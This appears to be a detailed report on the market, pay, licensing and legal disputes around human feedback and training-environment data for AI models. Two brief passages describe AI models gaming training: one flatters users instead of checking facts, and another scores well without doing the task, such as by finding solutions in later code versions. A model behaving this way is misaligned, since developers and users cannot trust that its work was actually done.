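*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes in Chinese a document that The Information obtained in July 2026. According to the summary, Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

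Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030, so it must plan either to charge more for each hour of expert work or to sell the same work several times. It also expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by then, with the rest coming from other businesses that want to test and adapt models.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Foody also wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. A volunteer project could automate some of its checking in the same way, but it would have to pay for the models.

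Surge and Scale are older and, as of 2025, larger. Edwin Chen founded Surge around smaller, more carefully chosen groups of annotators, and the company has been profitable since its launch. Scale lost customers when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, but some major ones later returned. Handshake began as a job-hunting site for students and can offer data work to its 20 million alumni and graduate students. Snorkel AI sold annotation software before it started providing annotators as well.

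Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with these vendors. The estimate is rough, because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It still suggests that each laboratory spends, on average, less than a tenth of what Lord attributes to a leading American company.

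They also buy data domestically. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, lists prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of how a person used an app, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work. At these prices, 10,000 app records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million, about as much as OpenAssistant's entire output would have cost at the higher rates in the table.

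### High hourly rates and unsteady work

Pay varies more than tenfold between kinds of work. Bloomberg collected the highest rates below from recruiters' advertisements, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats them. The copywriting offer is from an excerpt on the blog beSpacific, and the Chinese rates are from Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

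| Work | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers for Meta's Community Alignment dataset | $28–90 an hour |
| Annotating for Surge | about $30 an hour |
| Copywriting | from $45 an hour |
| Software engineering | up to $120 an hour |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 an hour |
| Civil rights law | up to $400 an hour |
| Professional work on Alibaba's and ByteDance's platforms | $15–74 per task, which can take hours |

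An advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to what people earn in a year. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network. Mercor's payments for six months were two thirds of $614 million, or about $410 million, which would be about $82 each if divided equally among them. Most of the five million must have earned little or nothing.

The work can also end without warning. A screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpts was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and spent some of that time waiting in a video call to speak to a reviewer. In 2025 research by the Communications Workers of America, a union, 22% of workers who train AI systems said they had experienced homelessness, Futurism reports. A union's survey may over-represent workers with complaints, so the rate across the industry could be lower. Even so, the finding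 is hard to reconcile with the picture of lawyers earning $400 an hour.

High rates matter to a volunteer project because experts give up that pay when they work for free. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a volunteer task in 2026 may be turning down $4,000. The young programmers who volunteered for OpenAssistant in 2023 mostly had no such offer.

### From rating answers to writing rubrics

Companies still buy example answers and preferences, according to Chen, but the growth is in other products. A preference shows which answer won but not why, so a model may learn a trick such as complimenting the user rather than checking its facts. By 2024, experts were already labelling legal and medical answers, which an AI executive described to Fortune (2024) as "a crazy use of legal hours". But an expert who only chooses between answers gives the model very little of what they know.

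A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular request, each worth a number of points. Training with rubrics works much as in RLHF, but the score comes from a second model that checks each answer against every criterion and adds up the points.

In an invented example, a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord who has kept a $900 deposit for six weeks. The tenant pastes in the lease, which requires the landlord to return the deposit or list the deductions within 30 days.

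| Criterion | Points | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the 30-day limit in the lease | 3 | Yes | No |
| Points out that the landlord has listed no deductions | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for the $900 by a specific date | 2 | No | Yes |
| Is polite and shorter than 200 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a law or court case that does not exist | −5 | No | Yes |
| Total, out of 9 | | 7 | 1 |

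A hurried labeller might well have preferred Letter B because its invented court case looks impressive. The rubric penalises the invented case heavily, and the expert doesn't have to read either letter.

Real rubrics are longer. In a medical benchmark published by OpenAI, the rubric for a request about an unresponsive neighbour awards points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and it has 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000. People who write rubrics told The Verge that refining one often takes ten hours or more, and people in the industry said that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At ten hours each, 10,000 rubrics would cost $4.5 million in wages at $45 an hour, and 100,000 would cost $120 million at $120 an hour.

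Rubrics should be attractive to a public project because a rubric, unlike a preference label, applies to any answer from any model. Developers can keep using it until the request becomes too easy for models.

### Simulated workplaces

Many jobs involve using a computer, so companies also buy software for models to practise on, which the industry calls reinforcement learning environments. An environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website with made-up listings, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates. The model clicks and types to use the site, and a program checks whether it found the right flat.

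For the best available price survey, Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at laboratories and at startups that build these environments.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its automatic check | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

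The price of a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. It also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies and reuses them for new models, which makes them an investment, unlike preference labels. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

If an exclusive task costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, 75% to 80% of its price pays for exclusivity. A public dataset can't offer that advantage over competitors, but a university group doesn't need it, so volunteers would only have to match the much lower non-exclusive price.

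Some evidence suggests that a modest number of tasks can improve a model. Mercor reports that training a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,928 expert-written tasks raised its success rate on 480 separate test tasks from 16% to 27%. Mercor sells such tasks and ran the test itself, and the result does not show how much the model improved at anything else. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, about the same range as OpenAssistant's 625,000 small tasks.

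### Can open projects follow?

Prime Intellect, a company that helps others train models, opened a public collection of environments called the Environments Hub in August 2025. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* compares it to GitHub, where programmers share code. The hub includes versions of well-known benchmarks, AI research problems and questions from textbooks. Prime Intellect offers bounties for some of these environments, so the hub is evidence that people will share environments openly, but not that they will build them without pay.

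Writing a rubric or task takes a much longer stretch of work than contributing to OpenAssistant did. At ten hours per rubric, its volunteers' estimated 52,000 hours would have produced about 5,200 rubrics, roughly half the smallest order a laboratory might place for one training run. The average volunteer gave less than four hours, too little to finish one. A successor would have to divide each rubric into small steps, as OpenAssistant did with conversations. One person could write the request, several could propose criteria, and others could try to write a bad answer that scores well.

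That last step would suit a crowd. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they worried most about models that earn a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the solution in later versions of the code they are supposed to fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. The interviewees also thought that subject knowledge and long experience using AI models mattered more than training in machine learning, and many technology enthusiasts have that experience with AI models.

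Evidence about the quality of open tasks is thin and mostly discouraging. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 checked tasks had serious problems. If the checkers chose tasks that models kept failing, the rate for the whole set would be lower. Paid work is not reliably better. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to hastily make faulty website copies that are useless for training.

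Poor quality can make even a free task expensive, because training on it costs money. The vendor Mechanize, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, makes this argument, and Barber and Denain cite its estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task. Suppose that a paid task costs $1,000 and 90% of paid tasks are sound, while volunteers' tasks cost nothing but only half are sound:

- paid: ($1,000 + $2,400) / 0.9 = $3,800 per sound task
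- free: $2,400 / 0.5 = $4,800 per sound task

The free tasks are the better value only if more than about 64% of them are sound. Mechanize's estimate favors its own business, which is selling expensive tasks, and a small project would use far less computing on each task. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the faulty tasks before training. Volunteers could catch many of them by attempting each other's tasks without seeing the answers. A project can also run a model on every task first and set aside those the model always or never solves, since the model learns nothing from them.

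Volunteers will remain unable to supply some kinds of task. Programmers already publish code with automatic tests, which is most of what a coding task needs, but realistic office tasks depend on a company's emails, calendars and accounts. Vendors in China buy these records from bankrupt firms, and one vendor, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. Volunteers cannot donate their employer's emails. Crowd-written data would therefore have a more severe version of OpenAssistant's shortage of pasted documents, just as demand for office tasks is growing.

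An open project would also need users who can afford to train on what it produces. Will Brown of Prime Intellect put the cost of a serious reinforcement learning run at hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025). Training for a narrow skill can cost far less, as SkyRL-SQL did at $360. University groups are therefore likely to benefit more from open collections that cover one such skill well than from small versions of everything the laboratories buy.

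## Licences, contracts and lawsuits: who owns feedback data

A training task that costs $2,000 to write costs nothing to copy. Economists call such data non-rival because one developer can train on it without leaving less for others. The owner can still exclude others by keeping the file secret. Once published, it becomes a public good, which people can use whether or not they helped pay for it.

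Suppose ten companies could each gain $300,000 from a preference dataset that costs $1 million to collect. Their combined gain would be three times the cost, but no company would pay for the data alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. If each could gain $2 million instead, every company would find it worthwhile to buy its own secret version. The ten would then spend $10 million, $9 million of it to repeat roughly the same work.

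### The case for secrecy and the case for release

Secrecy lets a company recover what it spends on data. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on human feedback would presumably spend less if rivals could copy the data for free. Buyers of training environments pay four to five times the ordinary price for exclusivity, which suggests that it is worth a lot to them. Secrecy can also protect privacy. Most of the requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, some of whom would surely object to seeing them published.

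The investment argument weakens as data ages. If preferences about an old model's answers are of little use for training a new one, as Lambert suspects, a company could publish them after two or three years and lose little. Vendors also offer a compromise, which is to sell the same task to several clients. Four or five sales at the ordinary price earn a vendor as much as one exclusive sale, and the clients share the cost without publishing anything. This doesn't help a university group that has no budget.

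The case for releasing feedback data is that secrecy duplicates costs and harms research. In the paper introducing HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues complain that most developers reveal too little about their preference data for others to make full use of the methods. Meta, for instance, gave only a combined total for the examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning and preference training. Nearly everything known about errors in purchased labels comes from datasets that their owners published, such as HH-RLHF, and outsiders can't tell whether unpublished datasets are any better.

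The duplication caused by secrecy is partly useful, because ten separately collected datasets contain different mistakes and ten buyers try different instructions. But the buyers often use the same few vendors, and nobody can compare the ten results, so much of what they might have learned is lost.

OpenAssistant's team seems to have minded free-riding less than the theory predicts, since it welcomed other groups' use of the data. Running the project was a bigger problem, so an open project may find volunteers easily and still need funding.

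### Why anyone pays for open data

NVIDIA's researchers present HelpSteer2 as an invitation to the community to build well-aligned AI systems, and Wang and colleagues describe HelpSteer3 as support for researchers who need varied preference data they can use commercially. They don't mention a business motive, but one is easy to infer. NVIDIA sells the chips used to train models, so anything that lets more groups train them enlarges its market. NVIDIA also wanted the data for its own use. It trained a 340-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, and publishing the data after that cost little extra.

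Meta's researchers offered Community Alignment as a resource for making models work better for a diverse global population. Any commercial reason must again be inferred, here from what Meta has said about its models. Linåker and colleagues quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the more people use Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". A dataset might attract developers in the same way. Meta may also have been more willing to release Community Alignment because it is about values and tastes, and so gave away little about coding or office work, where the laboratories compete hardest.

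The French government's compar:IA site aims to make the public more aware of how AI models differ and to supply French data to companies, researchers and public bodies, according to Termignon and colleagues. The project began with the question of how to make French training data available while respecting copyright. They also warn that private hoards of user data reduce competition, so it is reasonable to guess that the government also wants to help French AI companies, though this is not a stated aim. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate fund the site. Google, Microsoft and other companies donated computing credits at first, but the site now pays for its own use of models.

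Taxes are the textbook solution to free-riding, because people who benefit can't avoid contributing. It is hard to tell whether French taxpayers are getting much for their money. By February 2026, 778 people had requested access to the datasets on Hugging Face. Of the 25 who answered a survey, eight had used the data mostly to train models. Actual use could be considerably higher, because a second copy is available on a government site without a request.

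### What contributors sign away

Copyright gives the owner of feedback data little protection. In the United States it covers original expression, but not facts or the effort of collecting them. It therefore protects a written answer to a tax question, but probably not a record that someone preferred answer A to answer B, although the selection and arrangement of a whole dataset may get some protection. The European Union has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment. Its highest court ruled in 2004 that money spent creating data, rather than gathering existing data, doesn't count towards that investment, and it is arguable whether labels are created or gathered.

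Contracts therefore do most of the work, and they differ a great deal between kinds of contributor.

| Contributor | What the person agrees to | Who can train on the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant volunteer | Release under a public licence | Anyone |
| compar:IA visitor | Reuse of the conversation, by ticking a box | Anyone, except for some models' answers |
| Vendor's worker | Normally, transfer of all rights and confidentiality | The vendor's client |
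| Claude user | Training on conversations, unless the user opts out | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT user | Training on conversations, subject to settings and opt-outs | OpenAI |

Independent contractors in the United States usually own the copyright in what they write until they transfer it in writing, so vendors' contracts normally include a transfer. A physicist who signs such a contract can't donate an explanation written for the vendor to a public dataset. The physicist could still write a new explanation of the same idea, because copyright doesn't cover ideas, but a confidentiality clause may forbid describing the project.

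Users of commercial assistants are unpaid and usually sign away less. They can change a setting to keep their future conversations out of training. But Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, makes an exception for explicit feedback. If a user reports a conversation through the feedback buttons, Anthropic can use it to improve its models even if the user has opted out. Clicking thumbs-down on a bad answer may therefore let Anthropic use a private document that the user pasted earlier in the conversation.

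In one sense, volunteers give up the most control, because a public licence is practically impossible to take back. A volunteer who regrets an answer can ask the project to delete it, but anyone who has downloaded the file can keep using it. In return, volunteers can use everyone else's answers, which vendors' workers and ChatGPT's users cannot do with the data they help produce.

### What public licences allow

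Most open feedback datasets carry permissive licences, which allow almost any use, including commercial training, on light conditions.

| Dataset | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| HH-RLHF | MIT | Keep the notice |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | CC-BY-4.0 | Credit the source |
| WildChat | ODC-BY | Credit the source |
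| ShareGPT | CC0 | None |
| Dolly | CC-BY-SA 3.0 | Credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms |

Dolly's share-alike condition partly addresses free-riding. A company that publishes an improved version of the dataset has to let others use it, but it can still improve the data privately and release nothing. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, so the condition may not cover the models that companies sell.

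Permissive licences don't require companies to share what they build with the data, but companies sometimes do so anyway. NVIDIA used OpenAssistant's conversations to train a model that helped prepare HelpSteer2, a dataset it then published.

A developer also has to know which licence applies. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A small team that trusts the label on a download page may unknowingly break the original terms. A company with lawyers may avoid a dataset with an unclear licence altogether, and so get no benefit from its public release.

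Even a correctly copied licence covers only the rights that the publisher had. This is a particular problem for data that contain a model's answers.

### The restriction on AI feedback

Under OpenAI's terms, customers own the answers they receive but may not use them to develop competing models. Other large providers have similar rules. The restriction comes from the contract, since American copyright doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine.

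It is uncertain whom OpenAI's terms bind. Someone who publishes a ChatGPT conversation can waive their own rights in it, as ShareGPT's CC0 licence does, but can't cancel those terms. A developer who downloads the file without ever opening an OpenAI account has made no promise to OpenAI. However, most AI companies have accounts, and few would want to be the first to test the question in court. Wang and colleagues therefore regard GPT-4-labelled collections such as UltraFeedback as legally risky for businesses, even though they are free to download.

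NVIDIA wanted real users' requests without ChatGPT's answers. For HelpSteer2, it took most of its requests from ShareGPT and proceeded as follows:

1. It kept what the users had written and deleted everything that ChatGPT had written.
2. In conversations with several turns, which made up about 29% of the data, it filled the gaps with answers from its own 22-billion-parameter model. It had trained this model on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF.
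3. It collected two new final answers to each conversation from its own models, the openly licensed Mixtral model and Scale AI's workers.

OpenAssistant's volunteers thus helped NVIDIA in a way that has little to do with quality. Their conversations were a source of training data that came without a rival's conditions. (This holds only as far as the volunteers obeyed the rule against pasting in ChatGPT's answers.)

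HelpSteer3 followed the same plan on a larger scale, with answers from 17 models. Two of them, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, had terms that did not allow this use, so NVIDIA signed a contract with their maker, Mistral, for permission to use the models' answers and release them under CC-BY-4.0. A volunteer project could ask for a similar exception, but it has less to offer in return than a large customer.

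The workaround can make conversations incoherent, because a user's second message responds to ChatGPT's original answer, which NVIDIA replaced. For example, a request to "make the third suggestion cheaper" makes no sense if the new answer contains only two suggestions. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The method also excludes answers from the leading proprietary models, so labellers compare answers that may be weaker than the ones a developer now wants to improve on.

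compar:IA took the opposite approach and kept the proprietary models. Its data carry the French government's open licence, Etalab 2.0, but the answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones are for analysis and evaluation only, not training. Of the 104 models on the site, 29 are proprietary. If the site chose two different models at random for each comparison, the chance that neither was proprietary would be (75/104) × (74/103), or about 52%. The site's choices are not exactly random and its list has changed over time, so this is only a rough guide. Still, something like half of the 250,000 votes may involve an answer that nobody is supposed to train on. The vote itself is free to use, but a reward model can't learn much from a vote without both answers.

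### Disputes over copying rivals' models

Companies also accuse one another of ignoring these terms. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so Claude in effect served as DeepSeek's reward model. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers the same month.

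These allegations come from Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making them. If its count is right, the three companies collected about 100 times as many exchanges as OpenAssistant has messages. That scale is one indication of how attractive AI feedback is as a substitute for human work, even when using it is against the rules.

Providers can permit others to use their models' output, so using it is not always a violation. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists data distilled from models and datasets it commissioned among the company's sources. OpenAI reports using unnamed third-party models to make synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Neither company explains what permission it had.

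Human feedback from volunteers avoids the legal problems of AI feedback, which gives it an advantage even where its quality is lower. This advantage matters most to companies that sell models and worry about being sued, and less to academic groups that only publish research.

### Trade secrets and Meta's stake in Scale

Because copyright protection is so weak, companies fall back on trade-secret law. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing number of trade-secret cases partly to the lack of other protection for AI technology. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law prohibits stealing it, but not discovering the same thing independently. A volunteer project that wrote its own labelling guidelines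 and collected equally good data would not infringe anyone's trade secrets.

Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, accusing Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, of copying more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. Scale also alleged that Ling had met Foody, Mercor's chief executive, while working at Scale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) adds that the documents allegedly included strategies for a large customer.

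Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's secrets. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, it acknowledged that Ling had old documents on a personal drive but denied opening them. It had also offered to have Ling destroy the files.

The documents at issue describe customers, not labels. This suggests that part of a vendor's advantage lies in knowing what each laboratory wants next, which a public dataset does not supply. (A volunteer project that serves its own users has less need for this knowledge.)

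Hiring someone who knows a rival's methods is usually legal. In June 2026 a federal judge in California again dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, this time without permission to amend it. The judge held that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Scale's allegations are more specific, because they concern copied files. But the ruling suggests that much of what laboratories and vendors know about collecting feedback can move to competitors when employees change jobs.

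Scale had faced a different secrecy problem three months before its suit, when Meta bought 49% of the company. Gizmodo puts the investment at about $15 billion and Scale's value at $29 billion. A vendor can learn from its clients' requests and instructions what their models do badly and what they plan to improve, and Scale's clients included Meta's rivals. Reuters reported within days that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to leave. OpenAI left as well, though it said it had begun winding down the work before the deal. Some major customers later came back.

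A public dataset has no such conflict of interest, because every competitor sees the same data at the same time. For the same reason, a laboratory wouldn't use one for instructions that reveal its plans. Open projects can more plausibly replace the general data that every laboratory needs than the custom data a laboratory orders to set itself apart.

### The Mercor breach

Keeping data secret depends on the vendor that holds them. In 2025 a Surge AI document was found to be publicly accessible. It listed websites that annotators should and should not use in work on Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge quickly took the document down, and that Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge had reportedly written independently. A similar leak had already occurred at Scale.

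A far larger breach hit Mercor in March 2026. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect to AI models. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, cites reports that the attackers took several terabytes of data, potentially including sensitive personal information about contractors and applicants. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may also have exposed AI laboratories' training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

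Contractors have sued Mercor over a data breach, including in a class action that concerns more than 40,000 people. In *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven such suits by late April. The plaintiffs' claims include negligence, breach of privacy and breach of an implied contract, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. Some plaintiffs also object to how much data Mercor collected.

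The breach doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's business, given how fast the company grew in 2026. Either the laboratories were satisfied with Mercor's repairs or they had no better supplier.

An open project has no secret instructions to lose, but it may hold personal data. Vendors check degrees, identities and bank details because they have to select and pay people. compar:IA has no accounts, so an attacker would find much less there, but nobody can tell which of its users are experts. A project that wants to replace specialist labellers with volunteers would have to verify the volunteers' qualifications and protect those records on a limited budget.

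### When a volunteer project becomes a company

Public licences protect released data if a project later changes hands, but they don't oblige anyone to release more. This matters for projects like Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, and whose organisers formed a company in 2025. The company, now called Arena, sells evaluations to AI developers. It raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

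Voters on the site are still unpaid. They get free access to models and a public ranking, which may be all that most of them want. But visitors who were helping a university project in 2023 were, by 2026, also supplying material to a private company that charges for its analysis. Arena still publishes some data. Termignon and colleagues point out that sites of this kind typically release only part of what they collect, whereas compar:IA aims to publish everything that passes its privacy filter.

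The money may be what keeps Arena running, whereas OpenAssistant stayed a non-profit project and closed. Public funding, as in France, is a middle option, but it depends on governments continuing to approve the budget.

The practical safeguard for volunteers is a licence and a data release schedule set before they start contributing. The project can then change its future plans, but it can't take back contributions that are already public.

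### California's disclosure law

Even if feedback data stays private, disclosure laws might let the public learn what it consists of. California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and doesn't exempt small developers or open models. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

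The California law requires only a "high-level summary" of training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic kept to broad descriptions. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers human feedback in part of one sentence. That sentence mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", but does not indicate how many people OpenAI employed to provide feedback.

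xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, argues that California's disclosure law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure on the ground that large companies otherwise control what people know about systems they increasingly rely on.

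On 4 March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI had offered no proof of unique datasets, particular sizes or special processes that disclosure would destroy. The judge also found the law likely to survive the intermediate scrutiny that courts apply to commercial speech. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so it will not settle the main constitutional questions.

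xAI has a point about rivals if the state could demand real detail. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. But it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from summaries as vague as the ones now online.

### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty, which developers must meet using a fixed form. The duty covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, and applies to open models too. It took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

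The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a large company to list the top 10% of the domains it has scraped, measured by the amount of content. Purchased human feedback falls under "other sources of data", which requires only a yes-or-no answer and a description in the developer's own words. The Commission asked for less detail where it saw a risk to trade secrets.

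OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) devotes two sentences to data created by OpenAI and its vendors. They say that the data is meant to improve the model on a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of real office work. The summary doesn't name the vendors or say how much data they supplied, in which languages, or what the workers earned.

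The section on users is confusing. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The first question most likely concerns GPT-6 Astra itself, which was not yet on the market. A reader who stopped at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on user interactions at all.

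The rules for public datasets could also hide volunteers' contributions. A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used in the same medium, such as text. OpenAssistant has about 161,000 messages of roughly 400 characters each, or some 16 million tokens. If a developer trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens, nearly 2,000 times the size of OpenAssistant. The developer would not have to name OpenAssistant in the summary even if it supplied every human-written answer used in fine-tuning.

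If a small group fine-tunes someone else's model substantially enough for the Act to treat the group as the provider of a new model, it reports only the data used for its changes. OpenAssistant might then make up most of that data, and the group would have to name it.
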